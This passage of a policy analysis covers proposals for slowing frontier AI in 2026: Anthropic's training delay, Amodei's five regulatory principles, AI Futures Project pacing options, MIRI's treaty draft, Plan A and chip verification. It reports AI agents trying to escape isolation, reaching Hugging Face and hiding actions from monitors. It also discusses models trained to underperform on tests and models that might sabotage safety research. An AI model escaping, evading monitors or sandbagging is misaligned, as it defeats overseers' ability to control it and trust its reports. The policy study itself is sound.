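That pause lasted less than two weeks. During it, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their isolated environment and then closed the gaps they found, according to The Insider, a Russian news site. METR and Redwood Research announced in October that they had found further flaws in OpenAI's systems, including one that let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. Brockman said OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that the engineers could help with the security work, according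 to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

On November 30 Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving over 100 more. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

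Amodei argues that six weeks is a substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of the same length also sets a company back further as AI development speeds up. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, the company loses about as much progress in a six-week delay now as it would have lost in twelve weeks in 2025. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

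Investors didn't seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, though some funds had to buy them because an index provider was adding the company the same day. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic had already disclosed, in its October share prospectus, a delay of more than a month, and that it released new versions of two models ten days before the listing. Smaller research projects also continued during the delay.

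The more serious objection in Tech Trenches is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. The delay was probably real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But a rival considering whether to slow down too needs better evidence than the company's own statement.

### The White House Accord and Amodei's five principles

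On September 29 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A bad audit would embarrass a company, but the Accord has none of the other penalties that would make being careful the better choice in the two-company race.

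In his second pacing essay, Amodei asks Congress to pass a law, based on five principles, that would bind companies at or near the frontier. The first principle would require developers to assess a frontier model's risks when they begin training it, when their own staff begin using it, and before they release it, and to disclose serious incidents.

The second principle is compulsory testing and auditing by a government agency or government-licensed organisations. In June, Amodei proposed that the government be able to block a dangerous model's release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. He would now let it block training and internal use too. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face during an internal test, so a power to block only releases would have applied too late to prevent it.

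The third principle is embedded evaluators. The fourth is a waiting period before developers may use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. The fifth is pacing. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he considered two versions of it. The law could limit the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, or it could block the training or deployment of models that pass a capability threshold without matching safety measures. He prefers thresholds, which an agency would set. This makes his proposal similar to OpenAI's rising ceiling, with a regulator added.

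States could still pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed the federal rules would remain liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

Mowshowitz doubts that any legal specification could stop a determined company from gaming its risk assessment. He points out that Anthropic already has one safety document for California's AI law and a separate policy that it treats as the real one. The value of such reports therefore depends on who can check them against what happens inside the company.

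### What an embedded evaluator can see

Amodei takes the idea of placing evaluators inside AI companies from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its staff. An evaluator would have access to the company's offices, computer systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish findings with limited restrictions on confidential and security-sensitive material. Anthropic committed to this in September, and OpenAI followed.

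An evaluator who can read a developer's training records can check whether the developer trained its model to behave well during tests and whether it really delayed a training run, neither of which an outsider can tell from the finished model alone. METR used internal data and staff interviews to estimate how much Anthropic had sped up, and testing the public model could not have replaced them.

Access has already fallen short of the promise, according to Mowshowitz. Even companies with nothing shameful to hide have trade secrets, and protecting them makes full access expensive and awkward. One remedy is to let AI do some of the auditing. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, points out in *How to pace the US frontier* that people can shut down an AI auditor and wipe its memory, so it could read secret code and report only whether the company had broken a rule.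 However, both the company and the government would have to trust the auditing model.

### How much a waiting period slows AI down

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of Amodei's waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety and security research immediately.

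The effect depends on how fast AI systems would otherwise build their successors. In the simplest case, work on each new generation starts only when the waiting period after the last one ends. The number of generations a year would then be:

| Time to build each generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **120 days** | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| **30 days** | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
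| **5 days** | 73.0 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

A 14-day wait hardly matters at today's speeds, but if AI could build a successor in five days, the wait would cut the number of generations per year by almost three-quarters. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from accelerating. With a 90-day wait, a developer could get through at most about four generations a year, however fast its AI became.

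The real effect would be smaller than the table suggests. People and older models would continue their research during the wait, and a developer could make each generation a bigger step. The rule also needs a definition of a "significantly more capable" model. A company could release a series of small improvements, none of them significant by itself, or keep training one model indefinitely and claim it was never finished.

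Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He assumes that once recursive self-improvement takes off, AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks, while six 90-day waits would add up to almost 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Häggström would stop AI development altogether. He compares it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where a driver who slows down a little still goes over the edge. In Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

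### A pause that keeps customers

The AI Futures Project describes four ways the US government could slow American AI companies. The one that needs the least preparation is to order companies to use their compute only to run existing models for outside customers, and to leave any compute left over idle. The companies could not train new frontier models, but they would still earn money. The group sees this as a stopgap until rules that allow some training are ready.

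Evaluators would check that the work run on the company's chips came from outside customers. If penalties were harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be sufficient.

A company could cheat by arranging for a friendly customer to do its research. The customer would pay to run the model on thousands of programming problems, then mark the answers and send them back as training data. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on customers' use of their models. Even under these rules, a company could produce a large stock of training data before the pause began and use it afterwards. Its human researchers could also keep finding ways to run models with less computation, so the same chips would do more when training resumed.

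### Minimum shares for customers and safety

The next option lets some training continue. Companies might have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research whose results they publish. A company with 100,000 chips would then have at most 5,000 left for making its AI more capable.

The publication requirement means a regulator doesn't have to decide which research counts as safety research. A regulator would struggle to do so, because a study of how a model reasons might help its developer detect lies or build a better reasoner, and the company knows far more about the research. A company that used its safety share to make its models more capable would have to publish the results, so it would bear the whole cost and give every competitor the benefit.

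The AI Futures Project would start with a minimum of about 5 percent, so little would be lost if companies misused all of it. Companies would publish results and code by default, but too much openness would make the research less useful, because companies would avoid running safety experiments on their real code. Evaluators with access to the full records would therefore decide which details, such as a model's design, could stay secret, and would make sure companies published any advance in capability. If the arrangement produced safety research without much gain in capability, the government would raise the minimum to 25 percent.

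The government would also test each company's best internal models and tighten the shares if the models improved too quickly. That would give companies a reason to train models to do badly on the tests. To detect this, evaluators could retrain a copy of the model on AI research tasks to see whether hidden ability appeared, and could have AI auditors search the company's records for signs that it had trained the model to do badly.

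Even with honest reporting, a fixed share has a timing problem. The AI Futures Project expects it to add most of the extra time while AI is still fairly weak, and less later, when the danger is greater and capable models could help most with safety research.

### Only older models for AI research

Under the third option, companies could use AI in their AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. This is a longer version of Amodei's waiting period, which would last up to three months. It would slow progress less than minimum shares at first, but more later.

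It also gives society some warning. Companies could sell a new model to the public months before their own researchers could use it, whereas researchers usually get it first. And for nine months, the model would have no chance to sabotage safety research or shape its successor to share its goals. During that time, people might notice something wrong with it.

Evaluators would read records of what the newer models were doing and decide whether any of it counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible after some trial and error. Exceptions would create the hardest cases, because a company allowed to use newer models for safety research could describe other research as safety research. The group therefore suggests either having no exceptions or allowing newer models only in safety work that the company publishes. A company might also keep retraining an old model and claim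 that its age had not changed, so the rule would need to treat a model as new whenever its parameters changed by more than a trivial amount.

### A limit on risk

The AI Futures Project prefers a fourth option, which limits the danger directly. Several independent assessors would work inside each company and estimate the chance that its operations over the coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company. It would require each company's average to stay below a limit, such as 1 percent a month.

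A company close to the risk limit could slow down or make its work safer. It might choose a less efficient type of model whose reasoning people can follow, pay for more monitoring, or give a named person the authority to shut down a model that misbehaves. Minimum compute shares don't reward these measures. A risk limit would also let a company with a strong safety case move faster.

Assessors have to estimate the risk, because nobody can look it up in a company's records. Suppose three assessors with equal weights put it at 0.4, 0.8 and 2.4 percent a month. The average is 1.2 percent, so the company has to change something. If it persuades the most worried assessor to say 1.5 percent instead, the average falls to 0.9 percent and the company passes without becoming any safer. Companies would also lobby over the choice of assessors, and a government could pick assessors who would fail a company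 it disliked. The AI Futures Project admits that minimum shares are harder to abuse in this way, because they apply to everyone equally and a breach is easier to prove.

Existing outside assessments give little practice at this. METR's risk report on several companies, for example, contains no numerical estimate of risk.

### What 1 percent a month adds up to

The group explains the figure of 1 percent with an example. It starts from the same figures as Gan's model, an 18-month transition at full speed with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A limit on risk would bring that down to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each run a 1 percent risk every month, and the risks are independent, the total over 18 months is:

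1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) = 1 − 0.99^54 = 41.9 percent

But 18 months is how long the transition takes at full speed. Slowing it down is the whole purpose of the limit, and companies that use their full allowance for longer add up more risk:

| Length of the transition | Total risk at 1% a month per company | Monthly limit that keeps the total at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| **18 months** | 41.9% | 0.94% |
| **30 months** | 59.5% | 0.57% |
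| **60 months** | 83.6% | 0.28% |

After 46 months the total risk reaches 75 percent, the same as at full speed. A fourth company would raise the 18-month total to 51.5 percent. The AI Futures Project would vary the monthly limit because the early months are probably less dangerous than the later ones, but with only a monthly limit, the total would still grow with every delay and every new competitor. A limit on total risk would prevent this. Three companies could each be allowed a total of 15.7 percent, however long they took, keeping their combined risk to 40 percent.

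The AI Futures Project concedes that even a 1 percent risk is enormous by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1 percent risk spread evenly over a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and an AI accident could end humanity.

A total risk of 40 percent is also more than most of the standards for accepting risk would permit. With γ at 2, Jones's limit was about 30 percent even with unlimited wealth and doubled lifespans. The group defends 40 percent only as an improvement on 75. If its estimates are anywhere near right, a slowdown is easily worthwhile, because it removes 35 percentage points of risk, and removing less than one point is enough to justify a year's delay. The estimates are also a strong reason to find something better than a slowdown in one country.

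### When to begin

All the members of the AI Futures Project would slow AI development aggressively once AI can do the work of a company's entire software staff. Their median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to do so now. An early slowdown mostly delays the milestone and adds less time to the dangerous period after it. It may also use up some of the American lead.

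Waiting is also a problem because people may still be arguing about whether AI has reached the milestone when it reaches a more dangerous one. The group therefore wants companies and the government to try moderate versions now, particularly a safety share of 5 to 20 percent. Evaluators would learn which records they need, and companies would learn which rules are unworkable, before much depended on the answers.

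### Would China overtake?

The usual objection is that if American companies slow down, Chinese companies will continue at the same speed and take the lead. An analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, tests this by estimating how much of China's speed depends on America's. Chinese models have trailed American ones by six to seven months, but the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers couldn't follow American work.

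The larger figure is based on compute. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. It also estimates that distillation lets Chinese developers close about half of that gap. Chinese developers also save money by copying techniques that American companies have already proven, buying training materials after the price has fallen, and sometimes stealing secrets. They would have less to learn from if American models improved more slowly.

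These figures allow a rough estimate of how much minimum compute shares would shorten the American lead. Sixteen times as much compute is four doublings and gives a 13-month lead, so each doubling adds about 3.25 months. The AI Futures Project assumes that the 70 and 25 percent minimums would leave American developers with the equivalent of 10 percent of their compute for making AI more capable, counting the useful findings that leak from safety research. If they now spend half of their compute this way, that is a fivefold cut, or 2.3 doublings, which would shorten the lead from compute by about 7.5 months, to 5.5. If distillation still closed half of that gap, the United States would be almost three months ahead.

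ChinaTalk likewise concludes that limits on compute would use up much of the lead, but not all of it. Holding back releases would reduce the lead less, because it also delays what Chinese developers can copy. Even if my arithmetic is right, the relation between compute and progress comes from a period when people did most of the research, and a cut in compute might slow progress more once AI does it.

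The AI Futures Project puts America's current lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that if American companies halted, China would need about a year to catch up, because Chinese developers would have nobody to follow beyond that point. A slowdown in one country can therefore gain about a year at most. Anthropic's six-week wait would use about a fifth of a seven-month lead, but only if every other American company waited too.

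Less reassuringly, the gap varies by skill, and ChinaTalk finds that Chinese developers are closest in programming, the skill that matters most for automating AI research. American companies now hide their models' full reasoning to make distillation harder, but customers can still see the code the models write and the actions they take. However, the true gap may be wider than the measured one, which is based on release dates, because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months. ChinaTalk adds two months to the gap to account for this.

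Theft could matter more than any of these estimates. The AI Futures Project thinks that American companies are far from being able to stop a determined state from stealing their AI. If they race to superhuman AI with poor security, China may steal it soon afterwards, and their lead will have gained them nothing. A company that slows down to improve its security could end up further ahead when AI becomes superhuman. Anthropic gave this as one reason for its delay.

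The group says American companies can speed up again if China does catch up. That protects the American lead, but it doesn't protect the public, since the race would resume with more capable models and less time to spare. Amodei would combine a slowdown with tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would make the gap last longer. Any slowdown that outlasts the gap would require China's agreement.

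### Who benefits from the rules

Regulatory capture means that an industry or its leading company gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing it through "fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Large companies can afford evaluators, lawyers and idle chips more easily than a newcomer can. The accusation became more persuasive a year later, when somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to UA.News, one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise the bill, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

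Albergotti, who has covered technology companies for years, thinks that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe that AI is dangerous. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the argument about AI is public and most voters distrust the industry. Neither reply rules out regulatory capture, because sincere people can also write rules that suit them.

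The terms of the rules are better evidence. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up building products on existing models would be exempt. He also wants to keep state laws and liability, which a company seeking protection from competition would normally try to weaken. A waiting period slows the leader most, because companies behind it can keep catching up without advancing the frontier. The rules would still burden a newcomer that reached the frontier, but a government could reduce that burden by paying for the evaluators.

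Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length but says nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. In his June essay, Amodei did propose letting officials block models only for four named dangers, with protection against political favoritism. But that power covered only releases, and officials who can also stop training would need closer supervision. Enforcing minimum compute shares gives officials less discretion than judging risk does, which is a reason to prefer shares even though a well-run risk limit would do more.

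### The administration's opposition

The Trump administration has another argument against regulating AI besides the race with China. Albergotti describes Sacks's view that the frightening predictions have turned out wrong, and that AI is improving gradually in a healthy, competitive market. If Sacks is right, strict rules would delay useful products and prevent very little harm. The long decline of American nuclear construction shows how damaging overly strict rules can be.

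Sacks made that argument before the Hugging Face break-in and the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic. But someone who still expects gradual progress could accept a rule that allows only older models in AI research. The rule would have little effect if AI contributes little to that research. It would slow development sharply only if AI has begun to improve itself quickly, which Sacks thinks is unlikely.

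Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that their leaders support AI legislation but that the White House may not welcome it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so a federal law would probably need Republican votes unless Trump changed his mind. States have more room to act. California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws requiring developers to disclose safety information, and the AI Futures Project thinks that a state government could enforce some of its proposals.

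## Slowing development by international agreement

A slowdown in the United States alone could last about a year before China caught up. Two American research groups have written detailed plans for a longer slowdown that includes China. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) plan would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project's plan would let AI keep improving under a shared limit and put off superintelligence until 2040.

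### MIRI's draft agreement

Yudkowsky co-founded the nonprofit MIRI, and Soares is its president. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition of states led by the United States and China. They expect that if only those two countries stopped, a developer elsewhere would catch up within a couple of years, so the coalition would have to grow to include nearly every country.

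The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is over the limit. Companies could keep running the models they already have.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of compute, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do about 10^15 operations a second in theory and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At the practical rate, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24.

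These limits would soon stop working if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a single H100 two and a half years from now could do what 16 can do today, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

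The draft would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable or helps people evade inspection, with exemptions for narrow systems such as driverless cars. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. Inspectors would also make sure that permitted training runs used only approved methods. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had broken the research ban.

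Countries that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then any other means the coalition had to disrupt their work. The restrictions would end once researchers had years of success in solving alignment problems and governments had strong controls on misuse. No government is ready to sign such an agreement, so Scher and colleagues would introduce it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

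Scher and colleagues concede that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and technology companies and their investors would lose money. They accept this because they consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction intolerable. But if only people now alive count, a 10 percent risk doesn't justify a halt of several decades. About 0.75 percent of them die each year, so a 30-year halt would lead to the deaths of more than 22 percent of them if superintelligence would have ended all deaths, and 11 percent if it would have prevented half. A halt that long makes sense for someone who puts the risk much higher than 10 percent, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, or who gives weight to future generations. A five-year halt would lead to the deaths of less than 4 percent. Scher and colleagues agree that five years might reduce the risk substantially,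 but they want to be ready for a longer halt in case alignment turns out to be harder.

The draft also assumes that existing models are safe to keep using. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that limits on training would no longer be enough once developers had trained an AI that could do much of AI research. Inspectors would then have to control what people did with finished models, which is more intrusive. If Amodei is right that AI has been speeding up the development of its successors since the summer of 2026, developers may be close to training such an AI.

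### Plan A's rising ceiling

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year story about what its authors think the United States should do. They call it a recommendation, not a prediction. (The group was still revising it in late September, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026).)

In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, but the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training and selling models in inspected data centres, under a capability limit that both countries raise at the same time. The companies also have to publish how they train their models, though customers' conversations are supposed to stay private. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI that is about as capable as the best human experts.

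They stop there because people could still contain such AI even if it were untrustworthy. *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the project, describes data centres with outside connections so slow that copying out a model's parameters would take decades. Guards search visitors for storage drives, and AI systems from rival companies and countries watch one another. These precautions wouldn't contain a superintelligence. Billions of expert-level AIs then work on alignment until the governments are confident enough to go further.

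Most people would hardly experience Plan A as a slowdown. The economy would roughly double every year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8 percent of Americans would have jobs. A state dividend would support everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, put the chance of catastrophe under Plan A at about 15 percent in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). The group's estimates were 40 percent with a limit on risk in the United States alone and 75 percent at full speed. Its members give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

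The two groups disagree mainly about what is more likely to go wrong. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so they would stop development well before that point. The AI Futures Project expects any agreement to collapse eventually, so it wants to finish the safety work while the agreement lasts.

### How inspectors would verify a deal

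Frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips, and both plans start by controlling newly made ones. Only a few companies design these chips, chiefly Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and few can manufacture them, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. The two governments would order these companies to supply only licensed customers, and auditors in the factories would track where each chip went.

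Inspectors would then look for the chips that people already own. Most are in giant data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant can generate, and sales records would lead inspectors to many of the others. Scher and colleagues would add compulsory declarations, spying, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. They think a voluntary register would fail because each country would assume that the other was hiding some of its chips.

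Once inspectors had found the chips, the owners would move them to registered data centres that the other country could inspect. The last step, monitoring what the chips do there, relies on the least mature technology. One method is to tap a data centre's cables and copy the traffic for inspectors to examine. This could help them tell training from ordinary use, because chips that train a large model together constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while a customer's question and its answer are usually short. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on the links to the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data centre's price. Traffic between the chips inside is much heavier, so taps there would probably have to be phased in.

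Inspectors could check a small random sample of the work by running it again on their own computers and comparing the results. Suppose a company disguises a banned training run as 1,000 ordinary jobs, and inspectors rerun 1 percent of all jobs. The chance they miss every disguised job is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If the company needs only 100 disguised jobs, the chance rises to 37 percent.

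*Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare. Kokotajlo expects the first equipment to cost less than $10 billion and to add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Until the equipment is ready, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips, which would increase the risk of leaks. Both countries would have to admit inspectors at the same time to avoid the Baruch Plan's dispute over who goes first.

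### An atomic energy agency for AI

In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to inspect systems and require audits. Countries declare their nuclear material to the existing agency, and its inspectors measure it, seal it and check whether a significant amount is missing. For plutonium, that amount is 8 kilograms, roughly what a country would need for its first bomb. MIRI's limit of 16 chips is likewise meant to set the amount that counts as significant.

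But the agency can't punish anyone. It reports violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia each have a veto. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. An AI agency with the power to shut down an American or Chinese data centre would face the same disagreement over the veto as the Baruch Plan did.

Neither plan would create such an agency. MIRI's draft has an executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, and a technical body that coordinates limits and inspections. Each country could also gather its own evidence. Under Plan A, each government would regulate its own companies while the others watched. An international agency would be most useful to smaller countries, which can't deploy their own inspectors or satellites but would bear the consequences if the two powers overlooked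 something.

### Chips that inspectors can't find

The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. As a worst case, *Introducing Plan A* assumes that a government hides the other 1.5 percent and uses them all to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The group calculates that this government would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

A calculation gives a similar result. Suppose a leading company with a fifth of the world's compute could get from automated AI research to superintelligence in one year at full speed. If progress is proportional to compute, a secret project with 1.5 percent of the world's compute would need 13.3 years, because it would have 13.3 times less compute than the company.

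But better algorithms would let the hidden chips do more each year. If efficiency is multiplied by *g* every year, the project finishes after *T* years, where:

(*g*^*T* − 1)/ln *g* = 13.3

The same formula works for smaller hidden shares, with a larger number on the right:

| Hidden share of compute | No improvement in algorithms | 20% a year | 50% a year | Threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
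| **1.5%** | 13 years | 6.8 years | 4.6 years | 2.5 years |
| **0.5%** | 40 years | 12 years | 7.0 years | 3.5 years |
| **0.1%** | 200 years | 20 years | 11 years | 4.9 years |

If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a secret project with 1.5 percent of the world's chips needs only two and a half years to finish, and finding nearly all of those chips would delay it by less than another two and a half years. If improvement slows to 20 percent a year, finding them would delay the project by 13 years. Slowing algorithmic progress therefore protects much more than searching for the last hidden chips.

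The real times could be longer, because chips wear out and a secret project would have trouble finding power, parts and staff who keep quiet. They could be much shorter if the project began with a stolen copy of an expert-level model.

A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* (2026) quotes the group's estimate that China, if it began a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The group gives this range an 80 percent chance of containing the true figure. Its median estimate for a secret project was the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for detection. That many chips would exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under half an hour.

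Known smuggling is much smaller. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy roughly 430 H100s at MIRI's price. But C4ADS also describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, equivalent to about 150,000 H100s at the same price. Its owners may have ties to China. This doesn't prove that any chips went missing, but it would be difficult to trace that many through an opaque company.

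The AI Futures Project wants to restrict dangerous progress in algorithms while letting the world's supply of lawful compute grow, because a secret project can copy ideas but not chips. It also demands that companies publish their research, which works against this restriction because every published improvement helps the secret project too. One commenter on the group's announcement would restrict advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearance, as governments do with nuclear weapons. Another replied that if American and Chinese officials both knew about a very efficient algorithm, each government could run it secretly. Kokotajlo worries that such secrecy would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

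### Why China might agree

In Plan A's story, China accepts the agreement because it is losing the race. The United States has more compute, and its lead grows as AI takes over AI research, so an agreement that keeps the two countries level is better for China than finishing second. Chinese leaders also have their own reasons to fear social disruption and a loss of control.

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* disputes this. China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other industries, and its leaders may not believe that an eight-month gap in AI would be fatal. They would then have little reason to accept one of the most intrusive agreements in history. A member of the Plan A team replied that if China caught up, the United States would want a deal more. The country that is behind has more reason to sign, but the country that is ahead has to sign too. An agreement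 is most likely when both think they could lose the race, or when both fear that the winner would lose control of its AI.

Kokotajlo thinks this second fear makes AI different from nuclear weapons. A government is unlikely to lose control of its own bombs, and a president can't easily use them against domestic opponents. A government that feared its own superintelligence would have a reason to slow down regardless of what its rival did. He compares Plan A to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials coordinated constantly despite distrusting one another, and the Soviets spied on the atomic bomb programme throughout.

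### Why either side might leave

Inspection makes cheating less attractive because the other side notices sooner, but it can't settle disagreements about what counts as dangerous. In the Plan A story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while people use it. American assessors want to ban such AI because a model could pick up new abilities after its safety tests, but Chinese regulators think it is fine. The two presidents argue, threaten and bargain until China agrees to a ban that also applies to the United States.

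*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that most agreements exist to replace this kind of confrontation with a procedure. The Plan A team considered adding more structure but decided against it, reasoning that openness and case-by-case bargaining would still be better than the current race. They invited critics to suggest a better system. Designing one is hard because nobody can break a tie between only two members, and neither country wants others to outvote it.

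Arms-control treaties give some idea of how long an AI agreement might last. START, which limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in 1994. Its successor, New START, expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation during the war in Ukraine. Together the two treaties were in force for about three decades, with a gap of just over a year between them. Verification was not enough to keep the United States in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The deal took effect in January 2016, and President Trump withdrew from it in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying.

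If a deal has a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 57 percent chance of lasting the 11 years from 2029 to 2040 but only a 21 percent chance of lasting 30 years. At 3 percent a year, the chances are 72 and 40 percent. This favors Plan A's shorter schedule if a decade is enough to solve alignment. Kokotajlo isn't sure it is, even with AI doing most of the research.

Countries would also have more to gain from cheating on an AI treaty than on a nuclear arms treaty such as START. Hiding a few hundred warheads would have given either side very little advantage under START, but a hidden AI project might give a country a decisive advantage over its rivals.

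### What happens if a deal collapses

If an agreement collapsed, the world could be in more danger than if there had never been one. Under Plan A, countries would keep building data centres for years while holding back the most dangerous research they could be used for. Kokotajlo expects that countries would end up with 10 or even 100 times as much compute, which Tom Davidson, an AI researcher who has criticised Plan A, calls "dry tinder". If the speed of progress is proportional to compute, a transition that would have taken 18 months would take less than two months with 10 times as much compute, and less than a week with 100 times as much.

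Plan A would let each country destroy the other's new chips if the deal fails. Each country would hold switches that disable the other's chips, or companies would build data centres within the other side's reach, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The aim is to return both countries to where they started without killing anybody.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that valuable and deliberately vulnerable data centres invite attack. A country that expects to lose its computers may act first, perhaps because of a false alarm. He adds that the plan treats the host countries as convenient territory and overlooks that they have their own governments. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that a country whose economy relied less on AI could gain by destroying everyone's chips, even if nobody had broken the agreement.

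Limiting the number of chips from the start would leave less computing power available for rapid AI development if the agreement failed. One supporter thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years, even if research on algorithms continued at a slower pace. But any hidden chips would make up a larger share of the world's compute, and there would be fewer lawful AI systems to defend against whatever a secret project built.

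### Sabotage instead of trust

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI. A state could start by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then attack power supplies or data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and recommend building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

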